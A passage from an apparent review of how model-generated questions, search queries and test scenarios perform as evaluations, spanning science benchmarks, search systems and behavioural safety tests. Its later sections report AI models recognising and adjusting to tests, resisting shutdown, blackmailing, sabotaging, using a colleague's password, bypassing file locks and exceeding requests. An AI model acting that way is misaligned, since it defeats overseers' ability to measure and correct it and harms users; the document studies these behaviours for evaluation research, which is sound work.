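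The ratings don't predict how well the tasks rank models, either. In computational biology, both writers' tasks had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the human-written benchmark, although the judges clearly preferred Sol's. With ten models, the 95% interval is roughly 0.25 to 0.94. Without Claude Haiku 4.5, which was much weaker than the rest, both correlations fall to 0.67. Some of the human-benchmark scores came from a public leaderboard with different model settings, which may have lowered the correlations.

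In materials science, the judges again preferred Sol's tasks, but the correlation with the human-written benchmark was 0.38 for Sol's tasks and 0.59 for Opus's. These correlations are weak evidence about the generated tasks, because all ten models scored between 93% and 98% on the human-written benchmark and its ranking was therefore mostly noise. The generated tasks may well be the better test here, but neither the judges' ratings nor the human-written benchmark can establish that.

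*SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) relied even more on ratings. The researchers generated 2,703 questions about microscope images from scientific papers and had four leading models rate 200 of them. The models' average ratings for the same questions ranged from 3.86 to 4.71 out of 5, so the rating depends heavily on the choice of judge. The researchers call the ratings strong evidence of near-expert quality, but they had no human-written set for comparison.

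The ratings don't explain why GPT-5.5 chose exactly the right options on 54.6% of the questions, compared with 70.6% for the older GPT-5.2. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the newer model may be more cautious. It may also have handled the answer format differently, or some of its correct answers may have been marked wrong because the answer keys were faulty. As a judge, GPT-5.5 gave the lowest ratings of the four models, which fits the last explanation but doesn't prove it. Having microscopists check a few dozen questions would help settle which explanation is right.

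Ratings can also depend on a question's style. In *ExpertGenQA*, Shahgir, Lim and colleagues (2025) generated questions about American railway regulations and scored them with a reward model, which is trained to predict what people prefer. When GPT-4o rephrased the questions to sound more human while keeping their content, the scores rose sharply. The rephrased questions scored higher than those written by railway experts.

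The researchers also tested whether the questions were useful by training a small search model on each generated set and evaluating it on 147 expert-written questions. Before training, the model ranked the right passage first for 24% of them. Training raised this to 28%, 31% or 37%, depending on which of three methods generated the questions. The reward model's scores did not reflect those differences.

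## Questions that stand in for real users' questions

A search system has to work on whatever people type into it. Someone planning a winter trip to Harsay might type "harsay ferry november", or ask whether the ferry is running today, which a notice of the winter timetable wouldn't show. A language model writing questions from that notice is more likely to ask "How many times a day does the Harsay ferry sail between October and March?" That question is valid and has a correct answer, but a system that does well on questions like it can still do badly on the ones its users ask.

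### How a search test works

A search test needs a collection of documents, a set of queries, and relevance judgements, which record how useful each document is for each query. Nobody can read millions of documents for every query, so assessors usually judge only those that at least one competing system ranked near the top.

The simplest score is Hit@5, the share of queries for which a relevant document appears in the first five results. If a system ranks the ferry notice fourth for one query and ninth for another, its Hit@5 across the two is 50%. NDCG, which Otero and colleagues used, also increases when the retrieved documents are more relevant or when relevant documents are ranked higher.

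Keyword search looks for documents that contain the query's words and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search turns the query and the documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it can match "boat" with "ferry". Hybrid search runs both and merges the results. In a RAG system, a language model then uses the top results to answer the query.

### Generated queries can rank search systems well

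An early success came from TREC, a yearly series of search competitions that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises. For *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, researchers gave random web passages to GPT-4 and to T5, a smaller and older model, and had each write one query per passage. Professional assessors reviewed 97 of these queries and kept 31, dropping those that seemed unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages. The 2023 competition used these 31 queries alongside 51 real ones.

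The table shows how closely 31 search systems' ranking on the generated queries matched their ranking on the real queries, which people had judged.

| Who judged relevance for the generated queries | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| People | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 0.86 |
| Nobody; only the source passage counted as relevant | 0.16 |

A tau of 0.82 means that the two sets of queries gave the same order for about 91% of pairs of systems. This is a good result, but it applies to queries that had passed a strict human selection. Two-thirds of the models' queries failed that selection, so unselected queries might do worse.

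The tau of 0.16 shows the risk of a common shortcut, which is to treat every document as irrelevant except the one used to generate the question. The ferry company's home page might answer the timetable question just as well as the notice, but a system that ranked the home page first would get no credit. With this shortcut, the generated queries agreed with the real ones on only 58% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%.

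GPT-4's judgements worked much better, even though it gave the same grade as the human assessors for only 55% of the passages. Its mistakes seem to have largely averaged out. In *SynDL*, Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same level of agreement, a tau of 0.86, when GPT-4 judged results from the 2019 competition. That year had no generated queries, so the result is evidence about the judgements alone. Otero and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgements can still fail at the top of the ranking, although the top five systems of 2023 kept their order in *SynDL*.

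### Do generated queries favour related systems?

Many search systems use a language model to rank documents, so queries written by GPT-4 might favour systems built on GPT models. The 2024 study found no clear sign of this. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* studied the same competition again, using a statistical model to separate the effect of GPT-4's queries from the effect of its judgements.

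When people judged the results, GPT-4's queries raised a system's NDCG by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's judgements raised it by an estimated 0.21, but that figure depends on how the analysis treated the length of queries and documents, so its direction is more reliable than its size. The 0.06 figure is also less certain than it looks, because the 5,740 scores analysed came from only 82 queries, 18 of them written by GPT-4. The analysis accounted for the length and difficulty of individual queries but not for other differences between them.

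The evidence that GPT-4's judgements or queries favour GPT-based systems is weak and inconsistent. Its judgements raised those systems' scores by 0.03 on average precision and 0.02 on NDCG, though the NDCG difference could be due to chance. They slightly lowered the scores of systems that combined GPT and T5. The statistical model did not test whether GPT-4's *queries* favour GPT-based systems. Both papers assessed this from plots of the scores but reached different conclusions. The 2024 paper found no systematic advantage, while the later one concluded that GPT-based systems were consistently favoured. Rahmani and colleagues found no advantage when GPT-4 judged a larger set of generated queries. A large bias therefore seems unlikely in these tests, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. All three analyses use entries from the same year, when the models were much weaker than today's.

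### Searching for something half remembered

Another favourable case is the "tip of the tongue" query, in which someone describes a film, person or place whose name they can't recall. People post such descriptions on internet forums, often with mistakes and irrelevant memories. Arguello, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track*, compared three kinds of query:

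- 172 came from a film forum.
- 150 came from paid assessors, who looked at pictures and wrote a query when they recognised something but couldn't name it.
- 300 came from GPT-4o and a small Llama model, which received a summary of a Wikipedia page and instructions to describe its subject as a hazy memory.

The ranking of the 32 entries on the generated queries had a tau of 0.85 with their ranking on the forum queries, compared with 0.70 for the paid assessors' queries. So the generated queries were the better substitute for forum queries, at least for ranking these systems. The entries ranged from a system that found nothing to one with an NDCG of 0.68, and a range this wide makes high correlations easier to get. But that applies equally to the assessors' queries, so it doesn't explain the difference.

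How well generated queries stand in for real ones depends heavily on the prompt. In *Tip of the Tongue Query Elicitation for Simulated Evaluation*, He, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried 13 set-ups for generating film queries. They compared how 40 search systems ranked on the generated queries with how they ranked on forum queries about the same films.

| What GPT-4o received | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
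| Six example queries | 0.15 |
| Six example queries and a summary of the film's Wikipedia page | 0.46 |
| The summary and 13 rules | 0.65 |
| The summary, seven compulsory rules and seven optional ones | 0.76 |

Under the rules, the model had to express doubt, for example, and mix up a few details. The best set-up also used slightly less randomness than the other three in the table. Its tau of 0.76 is probably inflated because the researchers chose it for its agreement with these same forum queries. When they adapted it to other subjects, tau fell to 0.60 for landmarks and 0.64 for people, though they had only 22 and 70 real queries to compare against.

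The method also worked less well in some other languages. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 search systems in each of three languages. For the chosen set-ups, the average tau was 0.68 to 0.75 in Chinese, 0.62 to 0.73 in Korean and 0.52 to 0.54 in Japanese. Japanese queries worked better with English instructions and Chinese queries with translated instructions, while Korean showed no consistent difference. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers filled gaps in the real queries with machine translations from English.

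Generated queries suit tip-of-the-tongue search unusually well. Someone trying to name a film they have seen knows roughly what its Wikipedia page contains, so a model given that page has suitable information for writing the query and only has to make the details vaguer. In most other searches, users haven't read the document they need, so they lack the information the model is given.

### Retrieval settings and answering models

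Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, found that generated questions were more useful for deciding how many passages a RAG system should retrieve for each question than for deciding which language model should write the answers. They used two public datasets and two sets of real questions from employees of a software company, with about 100 human-written and 100 generated questions for each.

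The researchers compared four retrieval settings. When they scored the answers by their overlap in wording with a reference answer, the rankings on the two kinds of question had an average tau of 0.84. Other measures of similarity to the reference answer gave 0.67. But this ranking was easy to get right, because four settings make only six pairs and they differed mainly in how much text they retrieved. Retrieving more text usually worked better on both kinds of question.

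The average tau was only 0.08 on a measure of whether relevant passages came first in the results. Retrieving one passage was usually enough for a generated question, but performance clearly dropped on most of the human-written sets when the system retrieved only one. A tester who relied on this measure and the generated questions could conclude that one passage is enough for users too.

Rankings of five answering models on the generated questions did not reliably match their rankings on real users' questions, and some were close to reversed. GPT-4o wrote the generated questions and reference answers and was also one of the models tested, so self-bias is a possible cause. But the rankings also disagreed on measures that didn't use the reference answers. Another possible cause is that the generated questions were more specific. A vague question such as "What is a query in data connection?"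 leaves models more room to answer differently. With so few models and no significance tests, some of the disagreement may be chance. Still, the study doesn't support choosing an answering model using generated questions alone.

### A university chatbot

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared generated questions with real ones while building a chatbot for a faculty at Warsaw University of Technology. They generated questions from the faculty's web pages and documents using the default settings of Google's Gemini Notebook, and surveyed students about what they had recently needed to know.

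| | Generated | Students' |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| No single page to retrieve | 0% | 49% |
| Different pages needed | 165 | 53 |
| Questions answered by the three most-needed pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |

A generated question might ask what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while real students wrote questions such as "Timetable?" Almost half of the students' questions needed live data or personal information, or were too ambiguous to match to one page. A quarter of the remaining 165 concerned the university calendar.

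The researchers then tested three search set-ups, two of which used the same database software, Qdrant.

| Search set-up | Hit@5, generated | Hit@5, students' | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 s |
| Embedding search, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 s |
| Hybrid search, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 s |

Hit@5 was 29 to 37 points lower on the students' questions. The different mix of topics doesn't explain the whole drop, because scores also fell within six of the seven largest topics that the two sets shared. Some of the drop may come from the labelling, because a query like "Timetable?" could have several useful pages, but each student question had only one page labelled as correct.

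Someone relying on the generated questions would choose hybrid search, the slowest set-up. On the students' 165 questions, it found the right page 87 times, compared with 90 for embedding search in the same database. That three-question difference is too small to show that embedding search is better, and hybrid search may still have a small benefit. But there was no sign of the nearly five-point gain that the generated questions suggested, and hybrid search took 1.7 times as long as embedding search. It took eight times as long as the fastest set-up, though much of that difference came from the database.

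The students' questions also have a weakness as a test. Always returning the same five popular pages would have scored 54.5%, as much as the best search set-up. The five pages were picked with hindsight, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the search systems, but a score of around 54% on these questions is still poor evidence that a system can search at all. The same method scored only 23.3% on the generated questions, so they are a better check of whether a system can find pages across the whole collection.

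The gap may be smaller in actual use. People filling in a survey may write less than they would to a chatbot, and the 322 questions came from only 89 students. Gemini Notebook also wasn't told to write short questions.

### The Danish encyclopedia

Search logs avoid the problems of a survey. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) compared 1,000 real queries from the Danish national encyclopedia with three sets of 1,000 generated ones to find out how often a search system needs a language model to rewrite or expand a query before searching. In the most expensive method they tested, the model writes an imaginary answer and the system looks for documents that resemble it.

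The paper's headline finding greatly exaggerates the difference between generated and real queries. It reports that the generated queries implied a need for the model's help in over 90% of cases, while only 27.8% of real queries needed it, but these figures measure different things. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which ordinary hybrid search returned nothing. The 90% appears to come from the share of generated queries for which the system found something with the model's help. Hybrid search alone returned nothing for about 21% to 38% of the generated queries, depending on their style, and the figure for real queries falls within that range.

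One style of generated query still gave a different result from real queries. GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewritten one generated set as short keyword phrases. On that set, the share of queries for which the search found documents was 32.9 percentage points higher when searching with an imaginary answer than with hybrid search. On real queries, it was 14.2 points higher.

Using generated queries instead of real ones changed which system looked best. Hussain and Nielbo compared a method that uses an imaginary answer for every query with one that calls a language model only when hybrid search returns nothing. On real queries, the second method gave better answers, with an average rating of 4.08 out of 5 against 3.94, and took about a third less time. On generated keyword phrases, it did worse, at 4.47 against 4.61. On generated conversational questions, the two methods were practically tied.

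The keyword phrases averaged 6.5 words and the real queries 7.0, so length can't explain these results. Real users often typed the name of a topic, such as "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy), which keyword search can match directly to an article. The generated phrases were more like "impressionism French painting 19th-century style", which describes the topic with several broad terms.

### Why questions written from documents differ

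Unlike a user, a writer model starts with the answer, so it tends to use the document's terms and include enough detail to identify the document. In Warsaw, this probably helped keyword search, because a long generated question shares many words with its source page. In Denmark, the real queries often had more useful words than the generated ones because users typed the names of articles. Generated questions can therefore make keyword search look either better or worse than it is for real users.

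Hiding the document from the writer model doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may already know the answer. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, studied 77,004 generated queries on 100 topics for which crowdworkers had also written queries. One topic concerns a friend who is worried about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model's query mentioned prion disease and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms the searcher would probably learn only from the search results.

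The researchers flagged terms that appeared in relevant documents but not in the problem description or in any crowdworker's query. These made up 7.4% of the meaningful terms and occurred in 97 of the 100 topics. The true rate is probably lower, since human checkers confirmed only about two-thirds of a sample of them, and two of the five prompts deliberately showed the model material from the documents. The flagged terms explained less than 2% of the variation in overall test results. They make a query unrealistic, but they are probably not the main reason that generated tests give misleading results.

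The other two differences follow from how the questions are generated. A question drawn from a document always has an answer in the collection. And if the model writes questions for every document in turn, a page that nobody reads can produce as many questions as a heavily used one.

### What a prompt, a survey or a query log can repair

| Fault in the generated questions | Better prompt | Short survey | Query log |
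|---|---|---|---|
| Too long or formal | Often | Supplies examples | Supplies better examples |
| Terms that users wouldn't know | Partly | Helps to identify them | Helps to identify them |
| Topics spread too evenly | Only if the real mix is known | Gives a rough mix | Gives the actual mix |
| No unanswerable questions | Can add some | Shows common kinds | Shows how often they occur |

Style is the easiest fault to fix with a prompt. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) gave the writer model relevant examples of human queries for scientific papers. Judges found the resulting queries about as realistic as human-written ones and clearly preferred them to queries generated without the examples. This doesn't show that the queries rank search systems correctly, because Kruff and colleagues found that how closely generated queries resemble human ones doesn't always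 predict how closely their test results match.

Other instructions in a prompt can also override its examples. The original prompt for the Danish queries included real queries as a guide to style, but the generated ones still averaged 21.5 words. The same prompt required each question to make sense on its own and follow a set structure, such as a comparison or a list. Self-contained questions suit a factual test without documents, but people rarely type them into a search box.

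Filtering generated queries works better than prompting at keeping out terms that users wouldn't know. Ma and colleagues told the models to avoid unsupported concepts and gave them an example, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Selecting queries after generation eliminated 99% of the flagged terms. However, their method of flagging terms relies on a good collection of human queries on the same topics, so it can't replace collecting them.

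Tools such as DataMorgana let a tester set the shares of different question types, phrasings and levels of user expertise. *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* used DataMorgana and made half of its imagined users novices and half experts, which was sensible for a controlled experiment. But a company needs to know its own users' mix, and a writer model can't infer that from the documents.

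A survey or log can supply it. The tester can then reweight the generated questions without writing new ones:

weighted score = Σ rₖsₖ,

where rₖ is the share of real questions on topic k and sₖ is the system's score on generated questions about that topic. In Warsaw, class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones, so each generated question about schedules would count about 3.3 times. This wouldn't have repaired the whole test. The academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions but had no generated questions to reweight, and most of the drop in scores within topics would remain.

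Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch, which is enough to reveal a large problem. For example, if half of 100 independently collected questions have no answer in the documents, the true share is probably between 40% and 60%. But 50 to 100 questions are too few to choose between two similar search systems. The numbers given earlier for human test questions apply to that choice.

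A query log is better than model-written questions for estimating how often people ask about each topic, but a new service doesn't have one, and privacy rules often prevent access to existing logs. A log from an old search box may also poorly represent the questions a new chatbot will get, since people may type keywords into a search box and full sentences into a chatbot. And a log contains only queries, so someone still has to decide which documents are relevant to each one.

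Unanswerable test questions should include both generated questions and users' own. A tester can easily make some by removing a document from the collection and keeping the questions generated from it, which checks whether the system says that it can't find an answer. But those questions only cover things that someone once wrote down. The tester would need users' own questions to learn that many users want to know whether the ferry is running today, which the system can't answer without a live timetable.

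## Tests of how a model behaves

Some tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it knows. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the Harsay ferry sails four times a day in November, and keeps insisting after the chatbot quotes the notice that contradicts this. A model that gives in is sycophantic, meaning it tells people what they want to hear, and the tester counts how often it gives in. In other tests, testers look for dishonesty or attempts to avoid being shut down.

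Many questions about how a model behaves have no correct answer, so they carry a label marking which answer shows the behaviour. A wrong label is harder to notice than a wrong answer key. If every strong model fails a factual question, the tester has reason to suspect the key, but if they all pick an answer wrongly labelled "power-seeking", the result looks like a finding about the models.

### Asking models about themselves

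*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) is the starting point for generated tests of behaviour. One part, Advanced AI Risk, contains about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as desire for power and willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. People wrote roughly a third of the questions and an early version of Claude wrote the rest, so researchers can compare the two kinds on the same subjects.

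Perez and colleagues generated each question by giving a language model a description of the behaviour and some examples. They used a second model call to decide which answer showed the behaviour, and crowdworkers checked a sample. One question in the power category asks whether the model being tested will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human help. A model that answers "Of course, let's start doing that today" counts as power-seeking.

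The main published criticism is *Improving model-written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, which came out of a 2024 research programme. It tested two models on human-written and generated questions. On average, the rate at which GPT-3.5 showed the tested behaviour differed by 14 percentage points between the two sets, and Claude 3 Haiku's rate differed by 23. The differences were statistically significant in at least 14 of the 16 categories. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the generated ones.

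That last comparison may be misleading. The researchers report that labels were reversed throughout the power and wealth categories of the generated questions, but they don't say whether they corrected them before comparing the answers. If they didn't, Haiku's 88% should be 12%, and it was less power-seeking on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. Reversed labels can't explain all the gaps, though, because a category about a model cooperating with other versions of itself also had a gap of more than 40 points.

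Differences in format may explain some of the rest. The human-written questions had a consistent layout, always ended with "Answer:" and sometimes offered up to eight options. The generated ones had varied headings, never ended that way and always offered two options. Some generated items contained no question, and others appeared more than ten times. In a few, one option was marked "(CORRECT)" or followed by an instruction to pick it.

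The average gap shrank to two or three points when the researchers generated new questions with a newer model, but only when they also gave that model topics taken from the human-written questions. This suggests that much of the original gap arose because the two sets asked about different things. The researchers left those topics out of the final set to avoid copying the human-written questions' narrow coverage. They tested only two models, which is too few to show whether generated questions also change which model looks safest.

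The study's most useful remedy is to check the labels by telling a model to answer in the most power-seeking way possible, and then in the least power-seeking way. If the answers don't change, or change in the wrong direction, the question is probably unclear or mislabelled. The check has to allow for refusals and for questions that no model can answer as intended. For example, in some questions about self-awareness, the answer labelled as showing a lack of it was a claim to love spicy food, which current models won't make even when told to.

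### Stories with the answer built in

Social reasoning is easier to test because a story can determine the right answer. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduces BigToM, a test built from such stories. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. If Noor sees the swap, she believes the pitcher contains almond milk. If she doesn't, she still believes it contains oat milk.

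People designed the structure of these stories, and GPT-4 filled in the details one sentence at a time. A program then combined the sentences into different versions, turning 200 templates into 5,000 questions. A model that ignores the swap will give the right answer when Noor doesn't see it, so as a control, Gandhi and colleagues gave credit for that version only if the model also passed the one in which she does.

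Two hundred people rated stories from BigToM, crowdworkers and expert researchers for clarity, coherence and lack of ambiguity. BigToM's stories scored an average of 1.15 points higher than the crowdsourced ones and 0.26 points higher than the experts' stories. The choice of expert stories probably explains part of the lead over the experts. A researcher had altered some of them to trip up models, and these averaged 3.81, while the expert stories based on standard psychological tests averaged 4.42. BigToM's stories probably scored about the same as that second group.

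The participants also rated only the simplest kind of question, about what a character believes after seeing or missing an event. In a harder kind, the reader must infer the character's belief from their action. People answered only 72% to 82% of those correctly, and some of the questions seem flawed. In one published example, a neighbour replaces a teacher's package with one containing a scarf. The teacher then "retrieves the original package with the book", yet the answer marked correct is that she believes it contains a scarf. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the stories contain common-sense errors.

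GPT-4 did best on the test it wrote, but self-bias probably doesn't explain this, because it also outscored Claude 2 on a version Claude 2 wrote.

### Generating whole scenarios

A model's answer to a question about power may not predict what it does when it has the chance to take power. Newer tools therefore put the model in a situation and record what it does. Anthropic has used one of these tools, Petri, to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

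A Petri test starts with a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. A model called the auditor builds the situation, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. A judge then scores the whole conversation. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has 38 built-in scoring scales, each from 1 to 10.

Petri explores many behaviours, while a related tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often one behaviour occurs. A model analyses the researcher's description of the behaviour, writes scenarios that might bring it out, runs them with the tested model, and scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

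In one of three checks of Bloom, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, though with only 40 conversations the true figure could be roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The correlation may be lower for other judges or new behaviours, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

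Second, they instructed models to behave oddly, for instance by becoming more and more cheerful during a conversation, and tested whether Bloom could tell these models from normal ones. It could for nine of the ten oddities. The tenth was self-promotion, which the normal model showed about as often. This was a fairly easy check, since the models had received the same description of the behaviour that Bloom used to look for it. The result shows that Bloom can detect a strong tendency, but not that it can rank two models whose tendencies differ slightly.

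Third, Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as an existing Anthropic test of whether models favour themselves when acting as a neutral judge. Two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, and the researchers had given Bloom examples modelled on that test. The order also depended on settings such as how much the auditor reasoned. Changing that setting reduced agreement between the rankings to 0.38, where 1 means identical rankings. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased, but the other three changed places.

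The choice of auditor can also matter a great deal. The model told to become more cheerful scored about six points higher than the normal one when Opus 4.1 was the auditor, but only one point higher when GPT-5 was. A tester who used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

An absolute score from one of these tools therefore means little. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes Petri's absolute scores as largely arbitrary, because they depend on how many of the seed instructions could bring out the behaviour. A model that flatters the user in 12% of generated conversations won't necessarily flatter 12% of customers. Comparisons between models are more useful, as long as every model faces the same kinds of scenario.

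### When the model recognises the test

A model that suspects its behaviour is being tested can behave well until the test is over, which makes it look safer than it is. According to Anthropic, many capable models can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Arithmetic tests differ in this respect, because knowing that a problem comes from a test doesn't help a model to solve it.

Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. Of the 16 models Gupta and colleagues tested in 2025, four did so repeatedly: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Grok 4. Counting these remarks gives only a minimum for how often models suspect a test, because a model can suspect one without mentioning it.

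Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a stricter measure. They showed a judge model one generated conversation and one from real use, and asked which was real. The realism win rate is how often the judge picks the generated one. If the judge can't tell them apart, the rate should be about 50%.

In 50 generated coding sessions, the tested model, Sonnet 4.5, had to fix a bug but faced a test it could pass only by cheating. The realism win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real code, tool descriptions and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic sessions. That is mildly reassuring, but the judge could still spot most of these sessions, and a model might change its behaviour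 only when it is nearly certain that nobody is testing it.

Better materials don't help much when the situation is suspicious. In another scenario, the tested model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. With real materials alone, the realism win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the seed instruction with more plausible detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials as well raised it only to 19.3%. An auditor can avoid inconsistent files and odd-sounding users, but it has to keep the opportunity to resist shutdown because the test depends on it.

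Models also mistake real conversations for tests. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with each other, the judge tended to pick the ones involving harmful requests as tests. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 said they suspected a test in about 1% of their replies to real harmful messages. A 50% win rate is therefore too high a target for a scenario about harm, and the rate that real conversations of the same kind achieve is a fairer one.

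These comparisons are all between generated scenarios and real use. They show that generated scenarios look artificial, but not that human-written test scenarios would look less so. A person writing about an AI system facing shutdown would have similar trouble making the scenario look real.

### Making scenarios more realistic

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, the changes reduced Claude models' stated suspicion of being tested by a median of 47%. Some models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but they didn't necessarily behave better, because the opportunities for bad behaviour now came later and among more routine material, and some models seem to have missed them.

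In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the auditor drafted several possible messages at each turn. A separate copy of the tested model suggested how to make each one more like real use, then picked the most realistic revision. This took about as much compute as extending a test from 30 auditor turns to 235.

| Tested model | Realism win rate before | Realism win rate after | Concerning behaviour |
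|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The refined scenarios were longer and contained different situations, with fewer blunt requests and less pressure, so the last column reflects more than how each model behaves when it is less suspicious. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, which it usually took when it found documented wrongdoing and couldn't reach anyone in charge. The refined scenarios never put it in that position. Sonnet 4.6 had refused the openly harmful requests in the original scenarios, but in the refined ones it more often went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work.

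There is therefore a trade-off between realism and control over what the test measures. Every model's scenarios drifted from their seed instructions, and GPT-5.5's drifted most. GPT-5.5 considered the test's purpose in about 9% of its comments suggesting improvements, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. However, the gains in realism persisted in scenarios that stayed close to their instructions. Longer ordinary tests found more misbehaviour for the same money, and Ahlqvist and colleagues consider them the better choice for finding it in current models, which rarely seem to behave well only because they are being tested. The more realistic scenarios are worth their cost if the tester suspects that a model is doing this.

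Another approach starts from a real conversation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tests whether models do more than the user asked for. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one off partway and had an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. In one situation, the model can't submit its work with its own password, but a colleague's password is in a nearby file.

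On a sample of 90 tests, the continued sessions had a realism win rate of 42%, close to the 43% for the real sessions they came from. The rate was 29% for scenarios that the auditor built from scratch. The tested model voiced a possible suspicion in five of the full 900 tests, compared with one of 100 untouched real sessions.

The 42% mostly reflects the real material in the tests. The judge saw the real part of each session along with the generated part. The sample also came from only ten sessions, and the session a test started from accounted for 92% of the variation in realism. Realism that comes mostly from the real part may be enough in practice, since the tested model also sees both parts, but the model can still notice generated details. Kimi K3 remarked that an identifier the auditor had invented looked like a "fake mocked value".

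Percentages from different studies aren't comparable either. Scenarios built from scratch scored 29% here but between 1% and 14% in Ahlqvist and colleagues' main comparison. The two studies differed in their judges, scenarios and real conversations.

Test writers who start from real sessions still have to choose which situations to test. Lim and Neo tried three, and each of their three models behaved worst in a different one. DeepSeek V4 Pro's worst was using a colleague's password, GPT-5.6 Terra's was getting around a lock on a file, and Kimi K3's was making changes when the user had only asked a question. On average, moving a model from its best situation to its worst changed its score more than switching models did. An overall ranking would therefore depend heavily on how many scenarios of each kind the test included. As with search queries, only records of real use can show how common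 each situation is.

### Training on scenarios like the test

A developer can cheaply generate thousands of scenarios that resemble a test and train a model on them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this with three tests that give a model the opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the model had behaved well.

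Training on cases like the tests reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on them only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses brought it down to about 1%. But in separate audits of other situations, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the tests had not reduced misbehaviour.

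Training worked better with another set of conversations, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma and so has nothing to gain from breaking the rules. This set was about 1/28 the size of the larger one, but it improved test results by the same amount and led to the best results on the separate audits. Claude wrote both sets, so the first did worse because it was similar to the test, not because a model wrote it.

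As with paraphrased questions, the usual check for leaks would miss training on generated scenarios that resemble the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on generated dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Someone relying on a good score therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model on similar scenarios. If the developer did, or won't say, results from a different kind of scenario are better evidence of how the model will behave.

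## When one model writes the questions and answers them

A model that wrote a test may have an unfair advantage over other models, just as a model trained on similar scenarios does. This is the self-bias mentioned earlier, and it has four likely causes. The model may repeat mistakes it made in the answer key, so its wrong answers are marked correct. It may choose topics it is strong in, or find its own wording easier to understand. If it also grades free-form answers, it may grade its own too generously.

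### How wrong keys reward the writer

Suppose a model writes 100 questions and an answer key with 15 wrong answers. That model and one other then take the test, and each gives the true answer to 81 questions.

| | Writer | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 81 | 81 |
| Answers that match the 85 correct keys | 80 | 72 |
| Answers that match the 15 wrong keys | 12 | 2 |
| Score | 92 | 74 |

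The two models are equally good, but the one that wrote the questions scores 18 points higher. Its score is 11 points too high, because it gains 12 points by repeating its own errors in the answer key and loses one on a question that it got wrong in the key but now answers correctly. The other model's score is 7 points too low, because it gains two points by making the same errors as the writer but loses nine for correct answers that contradict errors in the key.

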